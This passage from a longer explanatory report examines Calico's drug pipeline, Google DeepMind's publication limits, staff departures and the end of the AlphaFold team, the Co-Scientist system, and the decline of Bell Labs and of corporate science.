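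Calico had already begun to strengthen its own drug development. In October 2025 it hired Philip Kym, who had just retired as AbbVie's head of medicinal chemistry, to run drug discovery. It had also licensed an antibody from the Chinese company Mabwell that blocks an inflammatory protein called IL-11. Pharmaphorum reported that some observers took this as a sign that Calico's own laboratories weren't producing enough. Calico may instead have licensed the antibody because scientists in Singapore and London had found in 2024 that blocking IL-11 made mice live more than 20% longer. Drug companies also routinely license each other's discoveries.

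In May 2026 Calico agreed to work with Nexo Therapeutics, a small company near Boston, on small molecules for proteins that are hard to target with drugs. Calico will choose the proteins, Nexo will help find molecules that act on them, and Calico will lead development and sales, according to Calico (2026). Nexo can supply some of the chemistry that AbbVie used to provide. AbbVie had an option to take over drugs from its partnership with Calico after early trials, but Calico will keep control of those it develops with Nexo. The companies didn't disclose how much money is involved.

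### The kidney antibody

The partnership's antibody for kidney disease, ABBV-CLS-628, is more closely connected to research on ageing. It blocks PAPP-A, an enzyme that releases the growth-promoting hormone IGF-1 from the proteins that bind it. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic found that mice without the gene for PAPP-A live about a third longer than normal. Kenyon's long-lived worms had a mutation in a related hormone pathway.

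Calico is testing the antibody in autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition in which growing cysts damage the kidneys. More than half of patients have kidney failure by age 60. Blocking PAPP-A might slow the cysts' growth by reducing free IGF-1 around them.

The Phase 2 trial began in the summer of 2025 at about 95 sites. Patients receive the antibody or a placebo through a drip every four weeks for 92 weeks, according to Calico (2025). The first patients will therefore finish treatment in about spring 2027. The FDA gave the drug "fast track" status in October 2025, which lets Calico consult the agency more often but is little evidence that the drug works.

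### What outsiders can judge

BioSpace wrote that the partners had "little to show" for their money. That is fair as a description of sales, but the lack of an approved drug is weak evidence that Calico did poor research. If each drug that enters human trials has a 10% chance of approval, the chance that all five of the partnership's drugs will fail is

0.9⁵ = 59%

Even a competent laboratory with five drugs would therefore see all of them fail more often than not, and some of these five are still in trials. This calculation treats the drugs as independent, but at least two work in much the same way, so the chance that all five fail is probably higher. New drugs also commonly take more than ten years to go from laboratory discovery to approval.

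Botstein's best-case timeline of ten years ends in 2026. Calico has a promising treatment for a very rare childhood disease and an antibody in mid-stage trials, but it hasn't shown that it can slow human ageing. Missing a best-case timeline doesn't mean the research has failed, but it does mean the work continues more because of Alphabet's patience than because of any result so far.

Outsiders can't compare these results with their full cost, because Alphabet combines Calico's finances with those of its other ventures in a segment called Other Bets. If Alphabet paid $1.75 billion into the partnership over eleven years, that was about $160 million a year, or 2% of the Other Bets loss in 2025. Calico's spending outside the partnership could be much larger or much smaller. Outsiders also can't tell how many failed experiments Calico has never published. Other laboratories could use those results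 to avoid repeating the same failures.

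## Publication limits, departures and the break-up of the AlphaFold team

Calico hired well-known biologists while saying little about its work. DeepMind, by contrast, had attracted AI researchers by publishing a great deal, which let them build a public reputation. From 2023 it held back more of its work on generative AI, systems such as Gemini that produce text, images or computer code. In 2026 it lost several of its best-known scientists to competitors and confirmed that it had broken up the AlphaFold team.

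### Why publishing helps a company to hire

Scientists use published papers to earn recognition from their peers and to show other employers what they can do. Keeping their best results secret makes both harder, so permission to publish is part of what a job is worth to them. If researchers accept lower pay in return, the company recovers some of the cost of open research, even if it never sells the results.

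The economist Scott Stern tested this idea in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Comparing average salaries at open and secretive companies would be misleading, because the ablest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern therefore surveyed biologists who were finishing their postdoctoral research and had received several job offers. He compared the offers made to the same person:

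discount = 1 − (salary offered with permission to publish ÷ salary offered without it)

Suppose a strong scientist gets two offers, $120,000 from a secretive company and $90,000 from an open one, while a weaker scientist gets only one offer, $60,000 from another secretive company. The strong scientist would have to give up 25% of the higher salary to be able to publish. Comparing average offers would not show this, because the average is $90,000 for both secretive and open companies.

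Stern's estimate was also about 25%. The discount remained when he left out offers from universities, but it appeared only when he compared offers to the same person. It may understate how much scientists like to publish, because companies that take part in open science can also learn from it, for example by hearing about others' results sooner, and so could be willing to pay more.

The study covered a small number of young biologists in the 1990s, so the figure may not apply to senior AI researchers. Jobs that allow publishing may also be more attractive in ways the survey didn't measure. Individuals also differ widely from the average. When a later survey asked PhD students how much extra pay they would want to give up publishing, some wanted a great deal and others nothing. More recent research suggests that some scientists accept lower pay for other job benefits too, as Stern found with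 publishing. According to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, able science and engineering graduates earn roughly 20% less at start-ups than at established firms, and those who choose start-ups particularly value autonomy and new technology.

A 25% discount is useful when employers offer similar salaries. Suppose a researcher earns $600,000 at a laboratory that allows publishing. A secretive competitor would have to offer more than

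$600,000 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = $800,000

But if the competitor offers $3 million in salary and shares, the researcher would value that as much as $2.25 million at the open laboratory, which is nearly four times their current pay. Permission to publish is then far too small a benefit to keep someone who cares about money. If the open laboratory stops its staff from publishing, it has to pay this researcher a third more to remain as attractive as before.

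### The turn to Gemini and the publication rules

Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT because it feared for its search business. After DeepMind merged with Google Brain, its researchers worked increasingly on Gemini. A former DeepMind engineer told Fortune that people hired before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and were "suddenly" expected to build Google products (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

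In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) gives the main changes:

- "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release.
- Researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing.
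- Google DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models.

Google had seen how open publication can help a competitor. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. The work had enormous spillovers, including to OpenAI, which used the design to build ChatGPT and then threatened Google's main source of profit. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one Google DeepMind researcher told the newspaper.

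ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that Google DeepMind also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' AI systems to avoid seeming hostile. Holding back a paper about a security flaw could harm people who use the flawed system as well as competitors, while holding back a new training method mainly affects competitors. One researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and some said the rules were the direct reason they left. They also complained that teams working on Gemini products got more resources than research teams.

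Google DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports the CEO's objection that the rules would slow progress in AI. Iris.ai is a start-up, and start-ups benefit from research that larger companies pay for and give away. That interest is a reason to discount the warning a little, though it could still be right.

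The six-month delay applied to generative AI. Google DeepMind has since published its AlphaGenome paper in *Nature* and released the weights of WeatherNext 2 for any use. It has been most open where publishing helps no important competitor, and more restrictive where Google or, as with AlphaFold 3, Isomorphic Labs has a product to protect. A company concerned with appropriability would behave this way. Under this pattern, the scientific work can stay fairly open while the AI methods behind it become more secret.

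### Noncompete clauses

Secrecy rules don't stop researchers from taking what they know to another employer. In the same month as the Financial Times story, Business Insider reported that some Google DeepMind staff had noncompete clauses, which barred them from working for a competitor for a time after leaving. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, the clauses applied to staff in Britain and could last up to a year, during which Google kept paying them.

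Researchers working on Gemini were especially likely to be affected by the noncompete clauses. One former employee asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start for a year, adding, "That's forever in AI." Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, had complained publicly about the clauses, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*.

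Futurism's *Salad Days* notes that noncompete clauses are legal and common in Britain if the employer specifies the business interests it is protecting. California, where Google has its headquarters, doesn't enforce them against ordinary employees. A researcher in Mountain View could therefore join OpenAI almost immediately, while a colleague in London might have to wait.

Like patents and secrecy, the clauses help a company keep more of the value of its research. A year's salary is a small price for keeping an important technique from a competitor while it is still new. But anyone choosing between DeepMind and another laboratory has to consider how hard it will be to leave. Science in general also loses, because a researcher who spends a year away from the field produces nothing for anybody during that time.

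### Jumper and Shazeer leave

In June 2026 Google lost two of its most prominent AI researchers within two days. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and was one of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to rehire him from the start-up Character.AI less than two years earlier, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. The next day Jumper, who had led the AlphaFold team, announced that he was joining Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed him.

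Shazeer's departure was mainly a loss to Gemini. Jumper's is more relevant to public-benefit science, but Google had already moved him to commercial work. The Decoder reported that earlier in 2026 he and Adler had joined "Code Strike", an internal team trying to improve Google's AI coding tools and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. This is the clearest case of product competition drawing people away from Google DeepMind's science.

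Neither Anthropic nor Jumper said what he would do at the company. Anthropic sells AI for biology and drug discovery, and in April it had bought Coefficient Bio, a small biotechnology start-up, for $400 million in shares. If Jumper returns to biology, his departure from Google could still be good for science, depending on how much Anthropic publishes.

People also had many reasons to leave that were unrelated to publishing. Current and former staff told Fortune about 60-hour weeks, frustration at falling behind competitors, and the chance to become rich from shares in laboratories that hadn't yet gone public (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google offered some staff large bonuses to stay. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter opposing a deal that let the US military use Gemini on classified networks, and Alex Turner,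 a safety researcher, resigned over it. Most of the staff who gave these accounts spoke anonymously and after a bad few months, so their accounts can't establish how important each reason was.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

In late July the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other projects, including Gemini-based tools, enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion, or to Isomorphic. Google DeepMind confirmed the moves. Moon (2026) covered the news on 29 July under the title *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, which is too strong because scientists can still use the free database and the prediction server.

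The team also broke up gradually. A spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. If so, they began around the time the AlphaFold 3 weights came out, long before Jumper resigned.

On 5 August, a week after the news, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and still leads Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced the same day that he was leaving to start a company.

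Three Google DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google denied this. A spokesperson said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that Google DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research.

It isn't clear how much control Hassabis has over science in the new arrangement. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini, "Frontier AI research" and the Gemini app, and described Hassabis's role in models and research as advisory, according to the messages Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff. Neither man said who would decide how much computing power the science teams get. Kavukcuoglu told staff that his main concern was delivering Google's plans for Gemini, as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

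Hassabis still runs Isomorphic directly and said he would spend more time on it. This could speed up the search for new drugs. But it also means that Hassabis, who decided to give AlphaFold away, now has most of his direct authority at a company that keeps its best models secret.

No further change to Hassabis's role had become public by early December. Google DeepMind released the AlphaGenome Atlas and launched WeatherNext 3 in September, but both projects must have been well under way before the reorganisation, so they are weak evidence of what the new managers will fund. Google's commercial models have also become somewhat more competitive. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates by August, but in October the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index. That may reduce the pressure to move scientists onto Gemini, although leads in this market rarely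 last long.

### What the figures on departures measure

The best data on the departures come from Zeki Data, a British company that gave its findings to Fortune in August 2026. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and it may have missed some people because it relied on public information.

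In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined Google DeepMind for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one, so the laboratory was still growing. But it was hiring a much smaller share of the researchers and engineers whom Zeki tracked across Europe, Africa and the Middle East: 18.6% in 2025–26, compared with 49% three years earlier. Of the people who left in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

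Comparing these two quarters may exaggerate the change. DeepMind merged with Google Brain in the second quarter of 2023, and the ratio of 12 would be too high if Zeki counted any of Brain's researchers as new arrivals. Zeki compiled its data before the third quarter of 2026 ended, and that quarter included the unusual departures of early August.

Comparisons with other laboratories are also difficult. In 2025 the ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic, but a fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if its staff are no more loyal:

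arrivals ÷ departures = 1 + (growth rate ÷ leaving rate)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at Google DeepMind and 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022. If 10% of staff left each company every year, Google DeepMind would hire 3.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic would hire 16.2. The difference in growth could therefore explain most of the gap between the two companies' ratios. The fall in Google DeepMind's own ratio is better evidence of a problem, though slower hiring would also cause it.

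The laboratory probably gained more specialists in language models and related systems than it lost, although Zeki reported a net loss. Zeki based this on the fact that 19.2% of the people who left were such specialists, compared with 15.6% of those who joined, but the two groups differ in size. If two people joined for every one who left, then for every 100 departures the laboratory gained about 31 of these specialists and lost about 19, though some of those it lost may have been unusually good.

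Zeki also found that Google DeepMind was gaining staff in machine learning for science and in robotics. This suggests that Google isn't simply winding down its scientific work. But Fortune's article doesn't break down the science category, and some of the new staff may be building commercial tools for scientists.

The figures for AlphaFold's creators seem to conflict. Zeki counted 13 departures among 29 authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper, or 45%, while the Financial Times reported that nearly a quarter had left. The two counts cover different groups:

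| | Zeki | Financial Times |
|---|---|---|
| Who was counted | 29 authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper | Full-time Google DeepMind authors of the AlphaFold papers |
| What counted as leaving | Leaving DeepMind | Leaving the company entirely |
| When | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Share who had left | 45% | Nearly a quarter |

A researcher who moved to Isomorphic has left DeepMind but not Alphabet, so Zeki may have counted some people whom the Financial Times did not. If six of Zeki's 13 had gone to Isomorphic, for example, the other seven would be 24% of the 29. The timing also matters a little, because Oriol Vinyals, who co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper, left with Dean in August. The paper has 34 authors, so Zeki left out five, perhaps because they were executives like Hassabis or worked elsewhere.

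### Products, a finished project or a new method

Some current and former staff think Gemini has displaced the long-term science that once attracted researchers to DeepMind. The transfer of Jumper and Adler to a coding team supports this view, as do the complaints that product teams get more resources. The best evidence would be how much computing and how many staff the science teams had before and after 2023, but Google doesn't publish those figures.

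John Moult, the co-founder of CASP, gives a simpler explanation. DeepMind chose protein structure because it offered a clear test of success, and the company passed it. He describes its position as "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose earlier work helped prepare the way for AlphaFold, told Scientific American that she would also have moved on: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Neither works for Google, and Marks's own field would suffer if they were wrong.

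Their argument is strongest for the problem AlphaFold 2 was built to solve and weaker for the questions that Moult considers unsolved. One of these is how other molecules bind to proteins, which Isomorphic is still working on with IsoDDE. Isomorphic doesn't release the results, so outside scientists lose more from the move of this unfinished work into a private company than from the end of a finished project.

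Kohli, Google DeepMind's head of scientific research, told the Financial Times that "the strategy has evolved". For nine years, his teams each worked towards one concrete goal, such as predicting protein structures. Google DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems meant to help scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their work. Kohli (2026) describes the older projects as attempts to solve "root node" problems, whose solution makes many others easier, and expects newer systems to propose their own hypotheses.

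These explanations can all be partly true. Google DeepMind could sensibly end a team that had met its goal, move some members to other scientific work and use others to improve its coding tools. Kohli's explanation is the hardest to judge because it depends on whether a general system can do as much for science as a team working on one problem. A general system also suits Google commercially in a way that AlphaFold 2, which had no such connection to a Google product, did not. Every improvement to Gemini would help the science, and every scientific user would be a possible customer, so managers would no longer have to choose so sharply between science and commercial work.

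### The AI co-scientist

Google's best-known system of this kind is the AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist. Google first described it in February 2025 and published a paper on it in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. It consists of several AI agents, each a copy of Gemini with its own instructions. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) explains how they work together:

1. A scientist enters a research goal, and a supervising agent divides it into tasks.
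2. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. Another groups similar ones together so that the search covers a wide range of ideas.
3. A reviewing agent checks each hypothesis for errors and novelty.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate, and picks a winner each time.
5. Another agent combines and improves the best hypotheses, which go back into the contest.
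6. A final agent looks for patterns in the debates, uses them to improve the next round and writes a proposal for the scientist.

The system ranks the hypotheses with Elo ratings, which chess players use. In the standard version, the expected chance that A beats B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons. If it loses to a lower-rated one, its rating falls by more than it would have risen after a win. This method can rank a large number of ideas without comparing every pair. But Gemini picks the winner of each comparison, so a highly rated idea can still be wrong. AlphaGo also improved through repeated contests, but the rules of Go determined who won, whereas only an experiment can show whether a biological hypothesis is right.

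Google and its partners have tested some of the proposals in laboratories. The system suggested existing drugs and drug combinations that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some stopped cancer cells from growing at doses that patients could realistically receive. This is a useful early result, but many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in people.

The system proposed new drug targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Drugs aimed at these targets reduced signs of scarring in organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory. Other scientists questioned how new this was. The drugs had already been studied for the same purpose, according to Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article.

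The most widely reported test of Google's AI co-scientist involved José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London, who study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can make them more dangerous. The team had spent years studying how one family of these elements reaches so many different species. They had found an answer in experiments but hadn't published it, so the system couldn't have drawn on it. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* describes how they gave the system the same question. Its top suggestion matched their answer, that the elements take tails from a range of viruses that infect bacteria.

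The system had a strong clue, because the researchers had supplied their own 2023 paper, which reported that the elements steal tails from viruses. At the time they thought this happened only inside a cell that the virus had also infected, but they later discovered that the elements could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. Putting the pieces together is still valuable, particularly as the experts had missed the connection for years, but it is less impressive than reaching the answer without the paper. A single question is also too little evidence to tell how often the system gets such questions right.

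Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that the published tests all come from biology, although Google says Co-Scientist will work in physics too. It also notes that most of the hypotheses were straightforward suggestions that a particular drug would treat a particular disease. FutureHouse, a non-profit, published a similar system called Robin in *Nature* on the same day, as Nature Asia reported. Scientists would therefore probably have had a tool of this kind soon without Google.

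The evidence for Co-Scientist is much weaker than the evidence for AlphaFold 2 from the CASP blind test. In a comparable test of Co-Scientist, experts and several AI systems would propose hypotheses about the same questions. Outside researchers would then test the hypotheses experimentally without knowing who proposed each one, and count failures as well as successes.

The terms of access also differ. In May Google invited individual researchers to register their interest in an experimental tool based on Co-Scientist. It was also testing a version for organisations with the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, the agricultural company Bayer Crop Science and the American national laboratories, and planned to offer it to more Google Cloud customers. Google's *Gemini for Science* presents such tools alongside AlphaFold and AlphaGenome as part of one programme. But Co-Scientist runs on Gemini, whose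 weights Google doesn't release, so Google can change the price or withdraw the tool, as it withdrew Streams.

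## Bell Labs and the decline of science in American companies

Competition with OpenAI and Anthropic has drawn some of Google DeepMind's scientists into commercial work. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, came under similar pressure a generation earlier. It was the best-known corporate laboratory of the twentieth century, and AT&T paid for it for almost sixty years with income from its telephone monopoly. After the government broke up the monopoly in 1984, the laboratory's basic research gradually shrank.

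### How callers paid for research

In 1956 AT&T controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones, as Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) report in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. AT&T's local telephone companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which used Bell Labs' technology.

Regulators limited what AT&T could charge. They let it cover its costs and earn a fair return on the money it had invested in the network:

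permitted revenue = operating costs + (permitted rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose a telephone company has operating costs of $1,000 million, and regulators allow it an 8% return on its $2,000 million of capital. It may collect $1,160 million, of which $160 million is profit. If it then spends $20 million on research and regulators count this as an operating cost, it may collect $1,180 million and still make $160 million. A company in a competitive market might not be able to raise its prices, and its profit would then fall to $140 million.

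In practice regulators could be slow to adjust charges and could reject some costs, so research wasn't completely free for AT&T's shareholders. But callers paid for most of it, and few of them could switch to another telephone company. Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, writes that a few pennies of every dollar people spent on toll calls supported research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric. By the early 1980s Bell Labs had about 25,000 staff and a budget of $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. These figures come from an article by Jon Gertner, a historian of the laboratory, quoted in Slashdot's *What Made Bell Labs So Successful?*

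### The transistor

AT&T's network amplified calls with vacuum tubes, which were bulky, used a lot of power and burned out. William Shockley's group at Bell Labs tried to make an amplifier from a semiconductor, a material whose ability to conduct electricity can be controlled. The group's designs used an electric field to control it, but the designs failed. In early 1946 Shockley asked John Bardeen, a physicist who had just arrived, to find out why.

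Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface were keeping the field out. Bell Labs encouraged him and Walter Brattain to study those electrons as a problem in basic physics. More than a year later, in November 1947, they made a chance discovery that led to the first transistor. AT&T gained a better component for its network, but most of the benefit went to others, since nearly every electronic device now contains transistors.

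Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs in its best years, let leading scientists choose how to approach a problem. But according to Riordan, they had to research topics that might improve AT&T's communications. Bell Labs produced the mathematical theory of information, the silicon solar cell and the Unix operating system.

### The 1956 decree and its effect on later inventions

In 1949 the American government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license its patents. It wanted to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep AT&T whole. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to:

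- license its 7,820 existing patents for free to any applicant except three large companies that already had licensing agreements with it
- license later patents for a reasonable fee
- stay out of every business except telecommunications.

AT&T had previously charged between 1% and 6% of the sale price of products that used its patents. To find out what difference free access made, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited AT&T's. An inventor still had to cite an AT&T patent after it became free to use. The study matched 4,533 AT&T patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners. The matched patents came from the same year and technical field and had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The effect of the decree is then

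effect = change in citations to AT&T's patents − change in citations to the matched patents

The two groups of patents received similar numbers of citations from 1949 to 1954. AT&T's patents began to receive more in 1955, a year before the decree, probably because AT&T had offered to license its patents in 1954 and other companies could anticipate the decree. The gap closed in 1960, when the average AT&T patent in the sample expired.

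Over the first five years, free licensing increased other companies' citations by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors, but about 6% for large, established companies. Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add some of them. But the two groups had similar records before 1955, which makes it hard to explain the increase without the decree.

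The increase appeared only outside telecommunications, where 58% of the patents had their main use. Competitors could now use AT&T's telephone technology for free, but they had no way to reach customers, because AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

AT&T built less on these patents after the decree, but the decline was smaller than the increase in other inventors' use of them. Watzinger and colleagues think regulation limited the decline, because AT&T earned its permitted return with or without royalties. A company that depended on patents for its profits might cut its research much more. The study is therefore good evidence that free access helps other inventors, but weak evidence that governments could impose it on any company without reducing research.

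### Bell Labs after the break-up

AT&T settled a second antitrust case in 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies at the start of 1984. It kept most of Bell Labs but had to compete with companies such as MCI for long-distance calls. Riordan writes that managers tried to protect basic research but found it increasingly hard to justify work that might not pay off within several years.

In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, along with much of Bell Labs. Lucent set up a group to create start-ups from inventions outside its main business, and the group had funded nine by mid-1998, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*. But Lucent couldn't afford as much research as AT&T had. Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* (2024) concludes that funding for fundamental research "effectively vanished" as successive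 owners divided the laboratory.

Nokia has owned Bell Labs since 2016. Marcus Weldon, its president until 2021, estimates that its staff has since fallen from more than 1,200 to about 600, according to IEEE ComSoc's *After Bell Labs*. Nokia replied that the laboratory was still important but was "entering a new chapter".

### Fewer scientific papers from companies

Other American companies also moved away from science. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, linked 452,297 scientific articles published between 1980 and 2006 to more than 4,000 listed companies. Among companies that published, the average number of articles a year fell by about 60%. The average number of patents roughly doubled.

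Part of the fall came from new companies that published little. Intel's founders, for example, chose not to have a separate research laboratory, according to Riordan. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, from about 19 articles a year to about 14 a decade later. The decline was largest in the most influential journals and close to zero in the least influential. IBM's articles fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

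Arora and colleagues tested three possible explanations:

- **Science had become less useful for inventing.** In that case, companies' patents should have cited fewer scientific articles, or older ones. Scientific articles instead made up a growing share of the citations, and their average age stayed at about ten years.
- **Research had become more expensive.** A company that already had a strong record in research should then have become more valuable, because competitors would have to pay more to match it. But among established publishers, the stock-market value associated with one article fell from about $900,000 in the 1980s to about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s.
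- **Companies still did the research but had stopped publishing it.** Buyers should then have kept paying extra for firms with good scientists. The extra amount they paid for a firm's published science fell almost to zero, while the amount they paid for its patents held up.

The evidence better fits a fourth explanation, that companies were gaining less from doing their own research, although the study couldn't rule out the other three. Universities and start-ups had begun to sell more inventions, and many companies had narrowed their range of products. Shareholders may also have become less patient. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) later found that inventions from universities and public institutes do reduce companies' demand for their own research. If so, some of the decline is a change in who does the research, not a loss to science.

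Competitors' use of published research may be another reason for the decline. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) examined 800,000 articles by 3,807 American companies from 1980 to 2015. They counted how often each company's articles were cited by its own patents and by those of firms selling similar products. Companies were worth more and published more when they used their own science, and the opposite was true when rivals used it. Both kinds of citation became more common over the period, but citations by rivals grew faster.

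The study isn't presented as proof of cause and effect. A promising field could attract a company and its rivals at the same time, for example, although differences in state tax credits helped to address this problem. The results fit Google DeepMind's decision to delay papers on generative AI, which its competitors could use. They also explain how a laboratory can have enormous spillovers and still pay for itself. Xerox earned back what it spent on its Palo Alto laboratory through the laser printer, which was close to its main business, even though other companies profited from many of the laboratory's other inventions.

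American companies still funded about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, or 43% of the national total. But less of their work reaches the scientific literature than it used to. In physics, people in private industry wrote about 10% of basic research articles in 1988 and less than 3% in 2005, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science*.

### AT&T and Alphabet compared

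| | AT&T before 1984 | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Source of profit | Telephone service, at regulated prices that covered research | Mainly advertising, at prices that no regulator sets |
| Competition | Little in telephone service until the 1970s | Strong in AI, especially since 2022 |
| Legal pressure to share | Free licences for patents issued before the 1956 decree, and reasonable fees for later ones | A court order to share some search data, but nothing similar for DeepMind's science |
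| Planning horizon | Decades | More than a decade for Calico, but months for new versions of Gemini |

Alphabet pays for its research out of its own profits, so it has more to gain from cutting it than AT&T did. But Alphabet could afford to spend much more on DeepMind than it does. In 1974 Bell Labs' non-military research and development cost about 2% of AT&T's revenue, according to IEEE ComSoc. The same share of Alphabet's 2025 revenue would be $8 billion, nearly five times DeepMind's 2024 turnover. Much of Bell Labs' money went on developing telephone equipment, however, so the 2% doesn't measure its spending on public-benefit science.

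AT&T was still very large after 1984 and hadn't run out of money, but its basic research suffered because it had to compete with companies that didn't support a similar laboratory. Alphabet's profits have also kept growing since ChatGPT appeared. Large profits therefore don't protect research if managers think a competitor threatens the main business.

Alphabet also has more legal freedom over its inventions than AT&T had. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors. But nobody has ordered Google to license DeepMind's inventions, so it could set its own terms for each version of AlphaFold.

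Bell Labs could wait a long time for results. Its engineers first described a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s, and technicians began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s. Because Page and Brin control Alphabet, it can also wait, but only for as long as they want it to.

AT&T also had a use for much of its science. Gertner thinks Bell Labs' main advantage may have been its connection to a factory and a network that could put good ideas into practice. Google uses its weather models in Search and Maps, but it had no product that needed protein structures. If companies mainly continue research they use themselves, as Arora and colleagues found, Google is more likely to keep funding weather forecasting than structural biology.

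### The price of a monopoly

Riordan admired the research that AT&T's monopoly paid for. Butler (2010) replied under the same title, *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, agreeing that the research had an enormous impact but pointing out that AT&T often delayed using it. A monopolist can wait until it has earned enough from its old equipment before introducing something better. In the 1950s an AT&T product typically lasted about 20 years, but by 1996 competition had cut that to about six months. Bell Labs' managers also failed to see the value of the Arpanet, which developed into the internet.

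Callers may also have paid far more for the monopoly than the research cost. Suppose it raised telephone bills by 10%, and research took 2% of the revenue:

extra cost to callers per dollar of research = 10 ÷ 2 = $5

The 10% is only an illustration. The true figure may have been much lower, because regulators held down AT&T's prices. But high prices also stop people from making calls they would have valued. In Marketplace's *Bell Labs, the research center behind the transistor and so much more* (2022), Riordan remembers paying $1 for the first minute of a coast-to-coast call. A government could have paid for the same research through taxes without protecting a telephone company from competition.

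Competition had a drawback too. Butler found that after 1984 inventions reached customers much faster but were increasingly small improvements. His objection is a good reason not to protect Google's position in search for the sake of its science, but a weaker reason for Alphabet not to spend its existing profits on research.

### New laboratories on the Bell Labs model

Some investors are now trying to recreate Bell Labs without a telephone monopoly. Episteme, a San Francisco organisation, names Bell Labs as an inspiration and plans to employ scientists directly and help them turn discoveries into something people can use. Its backers include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, according to Quartz. Periodic Labs, another new company, is building AI systems that can run physical experiments. It has raised more than $300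 million and hired over 20 researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

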